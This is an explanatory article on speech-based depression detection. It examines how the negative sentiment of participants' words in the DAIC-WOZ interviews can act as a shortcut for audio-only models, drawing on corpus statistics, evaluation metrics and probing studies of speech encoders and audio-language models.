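# Linguistic sentiment as a shortcut in speech-based mental health detection

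## How software judges depression from speech

Speech-based depression detection uses software to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, whether that person is depressed. Researchers mostly intend it for screening, since no specialist has to be present for the recording.

A recording holds evidence about mood in both the words and the voice. One person might say "I am fine" brightly, with a lift on the last word, while another says it flatly and quietly after a long pause. The linguistic sentiment, which is judged from the transcript alone, is positive in both cases. The recordings differ in acoustic affect, which is the mood or emotion in the pitch, loudness, timing and quality of the voice, regardless of the words. DeSouza, Robin and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression*, make the same distinction between what people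 say and how they sound. Software that works from audio receives both kinds of evidence, because the words are in the sound.

### What depression does to the voice

Clinicians have described depressed speech as low, slow, monotonous and hesitant for more than a century, and later measurements mostly support this description. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. Depressed people generally spoke more slowly and more quietly, with longer or more frequent pauses and a lower or less varied pitch. Their voice quality also changed, often becoming less clear or less steady, though the direction varied between studies.

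None of these changes is a dependable sign by itself. In *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026) pooled the six studies that gave usable figures for average pitch. Pitch was 1.82 hertz lower in the depressed groups, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56). In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, which covers two psychiatric cohorts, silence filled a little over half of the recording both when depressed patients told a negative story and when healthy controls did. The patients paused for longer in total, 47 seconds against 17, but their stories were also much longer, averaging 81 seconds against 31. The length of the patients' stories also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 104 seconds.

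Vocal signs of depression vary partly with its type. According to DeSouza and colleagues, early clinical reports found slow, monotonous speech most consistently in melancholic and psychotic depression, where movement and thought generally slow down. Some researchers found abnormal pauses only in certain tasks, such as counting aloud. Uy and colleagues describe a small dataset in which voice features tracked changes in the condition of people in the model's training data, but predictions for new people were close to chance. A detector for new people therefore has to combine many weak vocal cues, which a stronger cue of another kind in the training recordings can easily outweigh.

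### The interviews and their labels

Much of the field depends on one collection of recordings. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) presented interviews designed to support the diagnosis of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The part known as DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in English, each lasting between 7 and 35 minutes. Participants talk to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a researcher in another room ("WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz). *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of language-based detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from this corpus or a derivative of it.

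The corpus is officially divided into three sets. Developers fit a model on the training set, choose between versions of it on the development set, and keep the test set for the final score.

| Set | Participants | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 107 | 31 | 76 |
| Development | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| Test | 47 | 14 | 33 |
| All | 189 | 57 | 132 |

The totals and the first two rows follow *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020), and the test row follows *It Hears, It Sees too* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Some papers give 56 depressed participants instead of 57 because they use a count of the training set made before a correction reclassified one person as depressed. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022), for example, gives the older count of 30 depressed people and 77 others.

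Participants count as "depressed" here if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often each of eight problems has bothered them in the last two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 points ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a maximum of 24 (*Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech*, 2024). *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016), the paper for a competition that made DAIC-WOZ a standard benchmark, explains that the PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. It reports an average score of 6.67 across the training and development sets.

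The diagnostic label that a model learns to predict is based on whether a person's self-reported score reaches a cutoff. Several papers on DAIC-WOZ nevertheless describe participants as "diagnosed". *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) distinguishes predicting a screening label from making a clinical diagnosis. The cutoff also discards information, since people who score 10 and 24 get the same label while people who score 9 and 10 get opposite ones. The same paper re-scored the symptoms against what participants said in their interviews, which would have changed the label for 6 of the 189.

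### From a recording to a decision

*Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement* (Ravi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical detector in enough detail to show how it processes one interview.

1. Time labels in the corpus mark who is speaking when. The researchers use them to cut out the participant's speech and discard Ellie's.
2. They slice that speech into segments of 3.84 seconds, each made up of 61,440 measurements of the sound wave.
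3. Software turns each segment into features, the numbers that the model takes as input.
4. A neural network gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, which the researchers round to "not depressed" or "depressed".
5. They average these verdicts over all of the participant's segments. If more than half say "depressed", so does the decision about the person.

During training, every segment gets its speaker's label. If a depressed participant talks happily about a holiday for four seconds, that segment counts as an example of depressed speech, just like a four-second segment about sleepless nights.

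Other teams vary the last steps. *DepFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each test participant's 20 longest utterances and takes a majority vote. The baseline system of Valstar and colleagues classified the voice a hundred times a second and took a majority vote over the whole interview.

The features in the third step differ in how much of the wording they preserve. The oldest are acoustic measures that engineers designed by hand, such as pitch, loudness and the irregularity of the vocal folds' vibration. One widely used set describes each brief frame of sound with 130 such numbers. A pitch value contains almost no information about which word the speaker chose. A mel-spectrogram is less selective and records how much energy the sound has in each of 40 or 80 frequency bands, moment by moment. It can preserve a great deal of information about the words, and the speech recogniser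 Whisper uses one as its input to transcribe speech.

Newer detectors use a speech encoder, a network pretrained on large amounts of audio. The usual choices are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. Ravi and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged, run each segment through it, and train their own small network on its output, a list of 512 or 768 numbers for each frame. Li and colleagues report that such features consistently do better than hand-made ones, particularly where recordings are scarce. However, nobody can tell which property of the voice or the sentence any one of these numbers measures.

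An audio-language model joins a speech encoder to a language model so that it can give written answers about a recording. Qwen2-Audio, for example, combines Whisper with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to DAIC-WOZ and added facial data from the interviews. They removed Ellie's voice but kept her questions as text. They also supplied transcripts, so the model received the spoken words as both audio and text.

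### How researchers score a detector

One of the two measures that recur in this literature is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Suppose three depressed people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The depressed person has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

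The AUC measures only ranking. Macro-F1 measures the final yes-or-no decisions, and is used because plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, a useless program that called all 47 people "not depressed" would be right about 33 of them, an accuracy of 70%. A detector that found 8 of the 14 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 33 would also be right about 33 people, so it would have the same accuracy.

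The F1 score separates the two. For either class it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

For the depressed class, the detector has 8 hits, 6 misses and 8 false alarms, for an F1 score of 16/30, or 0.53. For the other class, it has 25 hits, 8 misses and 6 false alarms, for an F1 score of 50/64, or 0.78. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.66. A program that labels everyone as not depressed scores 0 for the depressed class and 0.83 for the other, an average of 0.41.

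Some existing audio detectors score close to chance. Li and colleagues retrained three of them and measured macro-F1 on a test set of 47 people, where tossing a coin for each person would score about 0.48. The detector using spectrograms scored 0.48, the one using spectrograms plus pitch scored 0.51, and the one using WavLM features scored 0.53. Much higher scores have been reported, but they tend to depend on small choices of method. In one baseline experiment by Ravi and colleagues on the 35-person development set, the same five networks scored 0.58 when their outputs were averaged and 0.69 when they were combined by voting.

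With so few participants, small differences in score mean little. If the detector in the example had identified one more depressed participant, its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.66 to 0.69, and papers have claimed progress from smaller gains. Ishikawa and Duke tested this on an extended version of the corpus with 56 test participants. They compared 96 model configurations, and the one that did best in cross-validation on the other participants ranked twentieth on the official test. When they repeatedly resampled the test participants, the configuration that had won the official test ranked first in only 32% of the draws.

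### Shortcuts

A good score doesn't show what a model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows well but fails when they are on a beach. The cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so it had learned to rely on the grass. In a medical example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

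An ordinary test set cannot reveal such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy problem in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but its performance collapses when the shapes swap corners, because it learned position and ignored shape. As long as the test images keep each shape in its usual corners, classifying by position gives the same score as classifying by shape.

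Li and colleagues found that in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, depressed participants' utterances are more often negative in content than other participants'. A model could therefore score better by treating negative words as a sign of depression, even on the test set, because those interviews come from the same collection. This sentiment shortcut, which Li and colleagues call semantic bias, uses linguistic sentiment to predict the diagnostic label when the model is meant to judge the voice.

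Testing on recordings from elsewhere is the usual remedy for shortcuts, but Uy and colleagues found that only 2 of their 68 studies had done it. Even that may not be enough here, because the same rule will also work on the second collection if depressed people there talk about unhappier things.

Whether the rule counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the software is for. Negative words are real evidence about mood, so a program that openly analyses transcripts has good reason to use them. Relying on them is harder to justify in a product whose makers say it detects mood from the voice. Such a product appeals partly because people cannot easily fake how they sound; Li and colleagues themselves describe speech as relatively hard to manipulate on purpose. People can control their words more easily, and those with masked depression habitually keep up neutral or cheerful talk. It therefore matters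 how much an audio detector's result depends on how a person sounds rather than on what the person is talking about.

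## Why sentiment tracks the diagnosis in clinical recordings

Depressed people talk more negatively in DAIC-WOZ partly because of depression itself and partly because of how researchers collected the interviews and labels. The effects of depression will be present wherever people use a detector, but the effects of the interview questions and the questionnaire may disappear in another setting, along with any accuracy a model gained from them.

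### Where the correlation comes from

Depression changes what people say. Tølbøll's *Linguistic features in depression* combined results from 26 papers. Depressed people used more negative emotion words than healthy people, with a Cohen's d of 0.72, and fewer positive ones, with a d of −0.38. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The link with severity was weaker, with correlations of 0.12 for negative words and −0.21 for positive ones.

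Word choice also varies with a person's current state. *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* reports that patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy for depression used more negative words at moments when their symptoms were worse (a standardised coefficient of 0.16) and more positive words when their symptoms were milder (−0.14). Korean patients with bipolar disorder likewise used more negative and fewer positive emotion words when depressed, according to *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*. *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder* compared 41 people with bipolar disorder and 150 with major depression while they were well, and found no significant difference in sentiment.

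Clinical interviews then ask about topics that bring out this difference. As *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) explains, clinicians ask patients a standard series of open questions to learn about their symptoms, history and functioning, and the DAIC-WOZ interviews imitate this. If the interviewer asks about sleep, a person with insomnia has something negative to report and a person who sleeps well does not. Questions about mood and past diagnoses work in the same way.

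The vocabulary of the interviews fits this explanation. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, analysed transcripts with LIWC, a program that counts how many of a speaker's words fall into categories such as "negative emotion" or "health". In DAIC-WOZ, depressed participants used more health words than the others (d = 0.49), and the difference in negative emotion words was the same size.

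The topic people are asked to talk about can affect how negative their language is as much as whether they are depressed. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, students recalled one sad and one happy memory. Negative words made up 2.0% of the sad accounts from students with depressive symptoms and 1.5% of those from other students. In the happy accounts, the figures were 1.5% and 0.9%. Across both groups, the share was 1.2% for happy memories and 1.8% for sad ones, a difference about as large as the gap between the groups. The share of positive words depended heavily on whether the memory was happy or sad but did not differ significantly between groups.

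The contrast was sharper in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, which found that college students with more depressive symptoms told negative stories in a more negative tone, but found no such link for positive stories. Tølbøll found no effect of task across the 26 papers, so the question's influence probably depends on the exact comparison.

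Sentiment also tracks the label because the PHQ-8 score behind it and the interview answers both come from the same person, and people differ in how readily they report distress. Someone who plays down problems will tend to score lower on the questionnaire and talk more cheerfully than an equally ill person who dwells on them.

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured an extreme form of this overlap. They interviewed 110 people at a university about their life history, then asked them ten yes-or-no questions about depression and calculated a symptom score from the answers. Language models estimated that score from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with it at 0.90 when based on the answers to the ten questions, but at 0.57 when based on the life history. The estimates correlated with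 a separate self-report questionnaire, the PHQ-9, at 0.53 and 0.55 respectively, so the ten questions no longer had an advantage.

Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination, because the material used to make the prediction also produced the score. The problem is milder in DAIC-WOZ, where the labels come from a questionnaire rather than the interview itself, so the correlations of about 0.55 are a better guide to that dataset than the 0.90. Even those correlations reflect everything a language model could find in a transcript, not just sentiment.

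### The audit of DAIC-WOZ

In the DepFlow paper, Li and colleagues measured the correlation in the DAIC-WOZ training set. They extracted the participants' utterances, dropped any shorter than one second, and used the language model DeepSeek R1 to label the remaining 9,234 as positive, neutral or negative.

| Sentiment of utterance | Healthy participants | Depressed participants |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35.2% | 30.0% |
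| Neutral | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Negative | 30.2% | 36.2% |

The neutral shares here are the remainder after subtracting the positive and negative shares. Healthy participants made more positive than negative remarks, and depressed participants did the reverse.

To see which combinations were unusually common, Li and colleagues calculated a Pearson residual for each cell of the table:

r_ij = (O_ij − E_ij) / √E_ij

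O_ij is the number of utterances observed in a cell, and E_ij is the number expected if sentiment and diagnosis were unrelated. Suppose depressed participants produced 30% of the utterances, close to their 29% share of the training set. That would be 2,770 utterances, of which about 886 would be expected to be negative. The observed rate of 36.2% gives about 1,003. The residual is therefore (1,003 − 886) / √886, or about 3.9, which is a clear excess of negative utterances.

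Squaring the six residuals and adding them gives the chi-square statistic, which Li and colleagues report as 38.03 with 2 degrees of freedom. If the utterances were all independent and sentiment were unrelated to diagnosis, a value that high would occur less than once in 100 million samples. Li and colleagues conclude that sentiment is "strongly coupled with diagnostic labels".

The percentages do not support "strongly" at the level of single utterances. Chi-square grows with the number of observations, so a weak relationship can produce a very large value. Cramér's V corrects for this and runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). For a table with two groups, it is

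V = √(χ² / N) = √(38.03 / 9,234) ≈ 0.06.

By a common rule of thumb, an association must reach 0.1 to count as even "small." The odds ratio also suggests a weak association. Depressed participants made 36.2 negative utterances for every 30.0 positive ones, and healthy participants made 30.2 for every 35.2, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4. If 30% of utterances come from depressed people, a negative utterance has a 34% chance of coming from a depressed speaker, and a positive one has a 27% chance.

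The p-value also overstates how certain the finding is. The 9,234 utterances come from only 107 people, and one person's remarks resemble each other. A gloomy speaker contributes dozens of negative utterances, which the test counts as dozens of separate pieces of evidence. The usual correction depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how alike the utterances of one person are. If each person contributes n utterances, they are worth only

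n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The training set has about 86 utterances per person. If ρ were as low as 0.05, those 86 would be worth about 16, the chi-square would fall from 38 to about 7, and the p-value would rise to about 0.03. The relationship is still probably real, since Yeh and colleagues compared whole people and found a difference in negative emotion words whose 95% confidence interval, from 0.17 to 0.82, excludes zero.

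Errors in the tags could distort the gap in either direction. Short answers are especially hard to judge because their sentiment depends on the question. For example, "not really" is negative after a question about enjoying life but positive after one about feeling low. Random errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. However, if the language model tends to label even calm mentions of therapy or illness as negative, the tags will exaggerate the gap. Yeh and colleagues point out that such annotations also vary with the model and the prompt.

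### How a weak signal adds up

Even if sentiment is only weakly related to the diagnosis in a single utterance, it can still be useful over a whole interview. A simple model based only on the percentages in the audit shows how.

1. Give each utterance a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how common its sentiment is among depressed people relative to healthy people. A negative utterance scores ln(36.2/30.2) = +0.181, a neutral one ln(33.8/34.6) = −0.023, and a positive one ln(30.0/35.2) = −0.160.
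2. Average these scores over the mix of utterances that each group produces. For depressed speakers, the average is 0.362 × 0.181 − 0.338 × 0.023 − 0.300 × 0.160, or about +0.0097. For healthy speakers, it is about −0.0096. Single utterances vary far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in both groups.
3. Add up the scores of one person's 86 utterances, treating them as independent. The average total is about +0.8 for depressed speakers and −0.8 for healthy ones. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of 86, to about 1.3.
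4. Work out how often a depressed speaker's total is higher than a healthy speaker's, which is the AUC. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, it is Φ(1.67 / √(1.30² + 1.28²)) = Φ(0.91), or about 0.82, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For a single pair of utterances, the same comparison gives an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The gap between the two groups' averages grows in proportion to the number of utterances, while the random variation grows more slowly. With the 20 utterances per person that Li and colleagues use in testing, the calculated AUC is 0.67.

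The AUC of 0.82 is too high for real interviews because the utterances are not independent. Some people are habitually cheerful whether or not they are depressed, and one unhappy topic can produce ten negative remarks in a row. Adding more remarks from the same person does little to average out these differences. With ρ = 0.05, as in the earlier example, the AUC falls to about 0.65.

That value of ρ is only an illustration, but measurements on whole people suggest a similar result. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a Cohen's d of 0.49 corresponds to an AUC of Φ(0.49/√2), or about 0.64. This figure is based on counts of negative emotion words, not tagged utterances, and a model that also used positive words might do somewhat better. Sentiment in DAIC-WOZ therefore seems to be a weak cue in a single utterance but a moderate one across all of a person's speech. A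 model may still rely on a moderate cue when the alternatives are the faint and inconsistent vocal signs of depression.

### Other corpora, languages and conditions

The correlation is less consistent elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues counted the same words in five corpora. A positive d means the depressed group used more of the words, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Corpus | Recordings | Source of label | Depressed / not | Negative emotion words, d | Positive emotion words, d |
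|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | Self-report | 56 / 133 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | −0.27 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | Self-report | 66 / 209 | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.79) | −0.13 |
| EATD | Chinese, set speaking tasks | Self-report | 30 / 132 | 0.05 (−0.35 to 0.49) | −0.28 |
| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | Diagnosis | 23 / 29 | 0.20 (−0.24 to 1.23) | −0.53 |
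| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | Clinician's rating | 85 / 14 | 0.26 (−0.34 to 0.85) | 0.49 |

Only the two English corpora show a clear excess of negative words, and both use the same style of interview. In the Chinese psychiatric consultations, the depressed group used more positive words than the comparison group, though the comparison group has only 14 people.

The Chinese results do not rule out a correlation as strong as the one in DAIC-WOZ, because their confidence intervals are wide. The dictionary also recognised only 72% to 83% of the Chinese words, against 96% in English, and half of the EATD transcripts contain at most 68 words or word fragments. EATD has self-reported labels and the smallest difference, but the table can't isolate the effect of the labels because language, setting and type of label change together.

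The language people speak is unlikely to explain the pattern on its own. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, and found a more negative tone among depressed people than among healthy people.

Ordinary medical visits are a useful contrast because depression is rarely the reason for them. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) studied 1,108 recorded primary-care visits, 253 of them with patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Negative emotion words made up 0.75% of all words spoken by patients and staff in visits with depressed patients, and 0.58% in the others. When only the patients' words were counted, the clearest difference in sentiment was that depressed patients had a slightly less positive tone. A classifier that used LIWC counts from the patients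 alone reached an AUC of only 0.56.

The patients' words still held useful information. A large language model reading the same patient transcripts reached 0.74, presumably because it could follow what patients were describing in addition to counting types of words. Transcription errors may also have made the word counts less reliable. Chen and colleagues used automatic transcription and measured a word error rate of 45% against 92 manual transcripts, though they consider this an overestimate.

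Evidence from everyday speech is mixed. In *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, the emotion words that phones picked up around their owners correlated only weakly with PHQ-8 scores (0.15 for negative words and −0.18 for positive ones), and neither correlation was statistically significant. *Fabla* reports a correlation of 0.29 between depression and negative emotion words in voice diaries, but it did not survive correction for multiple tests. By contrast, *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* reports a sharp difference between people with and without major depression in how many of their daily recordings had negative or positive valence.

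Sentiment may not differ measurably between groups even when the interview is about symptoms. *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents* found no significant difference between depressed adolescents and a control group in the negative emotions they expressed during a diagnostic interview (p = 0.076). Many of the answers were just "yes" or "no", words that carry little sentiment.

The clearest exception is a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that affects movement, thinking and mood. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model to detect psychiatric symptoms*, Nguyen, Titeux and colleagues (2026) recorded 89 French-speaking carriers of the gene. Each participant described a picture, retold Little Red Riding Hood, recounted the last 24 hours, and told a happy, a sad and an angry story. The researchers scored the emotional value of each word with a French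 dictionary and used software to detect negations, so that "I am not happy" would not count as positive.

Language features detected depression better than chance in two of the six tasks, with F1 scores of 0.66 for the fairy tale and 0.61 for the angry story. Nguyen and colleagues found that simpler sentences, lower word use and more silence indicated depression, obsessive behaviour or apathy. For the emotional values of the words, "no clear sentiment analysis pattern could be identified".

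Several features of the study could explain this. The fairy tale and picture tasks gave everyone much the same content, though a reading task would have made it identical, and the emotional stories had a prescribed mood. The labels came from neurologists' ratings, with a low threshold for depression, and Huntington's disease can impair emotional expression. The model was also trained on so few people that examining its features afterwards could miss a modest effect. Even so, the participants' language helped to identify depression with no visible contribution from sentiment.

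## How a model that hears only audio learns to use the words

An audio-only detector receives no transcript, but the recording still contains every word the participant spoke. A model can learn to use those words if its features represent them and if using them reduces its errors in training. Modern speech encoders do represent words. The evidence that models learn to use these words comes mostly from emotion recognition, where models name or rate the emotion in a short clip, so applying it to depression detectors is an inference.

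### How pretraining puts words into the features

An encoder such as HuBERT learns from unlabelled audio by filling in gaps.

1. The network divides the sound into frames, one every 20 milliseconds.
2. The training procedure hides stretches of at least ten frames, or 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for about three speech sounds.
3. The network uses the surrounding audio to guess which of a fixed set of sound categories belongs in each hidden frame.
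4. The procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the next guesses better.

If the hidden stretch is the end of "hopeless", the start of the word and the rest of the sentence make some endings much more likely than others. A network that keeps track of words will therefore predict the hidden audio better than one that tracks only the sound at each moment. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) explains that wav2vec 2.0 also learns by predicting masked speech, while Whisper is trained to recognise speech, which requires it to identify words.

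Researchers test what an encoder has learned by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal features. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained a probe to identify which of 8,217 words a single frame of English speech came from. The probe was rarely right when it used the output of the convolutional layers, which process the sound first, but its accuracy rose to just over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. In those layers, the features of a 20-millisecond frame from the middle of a word thus contain enough information to identify the whole word.

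The probe might have identified the word from nearby speech sounds. To check, Huo and Dunbar subtracted from each frame the average pattern for its three-sound sequence (its own speech sound and the one on either side). Accuracy in the best layers fell substantially for words of three to six sounds, but stayed well above the 50% achievable by guessing the most common word for each sequence. The encoders therefore represent words partly as units.

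This information is more available in some layers of the network than in others. According to the review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), the early layers of wav2vec 2.0 represent acoustic properties, later ones represent speech sounds and then word meaning, and the last ones represent speech sounds and acoustic properties again. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) found that layers 12 to 18 of the large version represent word identity about equally strongly. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) reports that which layers are best depends mainly on the encoder's pretraining task.

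Identifying a word is easier than representing its meaning. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared the features that six encoders produce for similar-sounding words, such as "dog" and "dig", and for synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". Similar-sounding pairs were closer together than synonyms in every layer of every encoder. Synonyms were still somewhat closer than random pairs, so the features contain some information about meaning.

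A model may be able to use a sentiment shortcut without knowing much about what words mean. Choi and colleagues also looked at a dataset of spoken commands on which simple classifiers using frozen encoder features had already exceeded 99% accuracy. A decision tree scored 100% using only a count of each word, with no information about meaning. A depression detector could similarly learn to associate the sound pattern of "therapy" with the depressed label. But without some representation of meaning, it would have to learn each word separately, and 107 training interviews contain few examples of most words.

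Encoders also represent the voice better than simpler features do. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 24 actors speaking the same two neutral sentences in eight emotions, so the words could not reveal the emotion. A linear classifier identified the emotion 63% of the time from HuBERT features, 54% from wav2vec features and 23% from mel-spectrograms, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An encoder-based detector may therefore outperform a spectrogram-based one without using the words.

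### What fine-tuning does with the words

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained encoder further on labelled recordings. Each update changes the weights to reduce errors on the labels, whether the useful information is a tone of voice or a word. If negative words tend to accompany a label, making those words easier to detect will reduce the errors, so training strengthens the part of the representation that encodes them.

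Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, showed this in an emotion model. They took a large wav2vec 2.0 encoder pretrained on 63,000 hours of audio and fine-tuned it on about 84 hours of podcast speech to predict human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the speaker is) and dominance (how in control the speaker seems).

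To isolate the words, the researchers automatically transcribed the recordings and used a speech synthesiser to read out the transcripts. The synthesiser had been trained to read sentences without regard to emotion, so on average any emotional information in its output came from the words. They ran the model on the synthetic clips and the original recordings, then repeated the test with a version in which they froze the encoder layers and trained only a small output layer.

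They measured agreement with the human ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations, and μ_x and μ_y are their averages. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike ordinary correlation, the coefficient falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too close together.

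| Encoder layers | Speech | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuned | Neutral synthetic | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Frozen | Original | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
| Frozen | Neutral synthetic | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The fine-tuned model kept about 61% of its valence agreement when synthetic speech replaced the emotional voice. Its arousal agreement almost disappeared, which suggests that little vocal emotion survived in the synthetic clips. The valence result may understate how much the model can get from words, since the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 34.7%. Words do not necessarily account for the same share of the model's judgement of a real recording, where the evidence from words and voice overlaps.

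The frozen version's failure surprised the researchers, because the encoder contained information about words. One likely reason is that the output layer used only the encoder's last layer, which in wav2vec 2.0 mostly represents acoustics again. On the original recordings, the frozen version's valence agreement was only 0.042 lower than the fine-tuned model's. Unless the synthetic voice disrupted the frozen version in some other way, a model can predict valence fairly well without using the words as the fine-tuned model does.

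Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then synthesised single words such as "dreadful", "commercial" and "excellent", put them into sentences such as "That was an excellent flight", and added negations. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average valence predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Synthetic speech | Negative word | Neutral word | Positive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.588 |
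| Word in a sentence | 0.395 | 0.565 | 0.692 |
| Word in a negated sentence | 0.372 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

Predicted valence rose from negative to positive words in every row, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Adding "really" or "somewhat" made no significant difference. Negation lowered the predictions for all three types of word, even though it should have made negative sentences more positive. Only the fall for neutral words was significant.

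In the training data, podcast clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings, with a correlation of −0.142. After fine-tuning, a probe could recover the number of negations from the encoder's features with 70% less error. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learned to treat negation itself as unpleasant. On the original test recordings, it tended to rate valence too low when a speaker used more negations. If they are right, the model learned a crude rule about words from a weak correlation, and that rule caused errors on real speech.

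A more recent study of Finnish conversation also links words with valence more than with arousal. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a model using audio and text reached a valence agreement of 0.428, compared with 0.270 for earlier audio-only models on the same data. Arousal agreement differed by at most 0.001. Using the words in such datasets is not necessarily a mistake, because the raters could hear what the speakers said.

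### What audio-language models do with the voice

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced information about speaking style through three audio-language models (Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma) and through Whisper's encoder alone. They used recordings of four people speaking the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered.

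Probes trained on three of the speakers and tested on the fourth recovered the style with a peak accuracy of 82% to 85%, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers asked the models to describe the tone, the written answers matched the style only 20% of the time for Qwen2-Audio, 23% for Chroma and 54% for Qwen2.5-Omni. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe still recovered the style with 78% to 80% accuracy in every layer of the language model, so the information was available just before the model produced its answer but had almost no influence on that answer.

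This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The probes learned the seven categories from labelled examples, while the models answered freely and software sorted their answers by keyword. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as wrong even though it reflects how the speech sounded. The prompt also began by asking what the person was saying, which may have drawn the models' attention to the words. These problems can't easily explain why Qwen2-Audio recognised 1% of whispered clips when Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94%.

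To measure what the answers did depend on, Koduru and colleagues defined a leakage ratio:

leakage = NMI(answer, words) / (NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style))

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is the NMI for words divided by the sum of the NMIs for words and style. The closer it is to 100%, the more the model's answer depends on which sentence the person spoke rather than how they spoke it. Qwen2-Audio had an NMI of 0.2335 for words and 0.0056 for style, so its ratio was 97.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni had NMIs of 0.1399 and 0.3740, for a ratio of 27.2%. Chroma's ratio was 84.4%.

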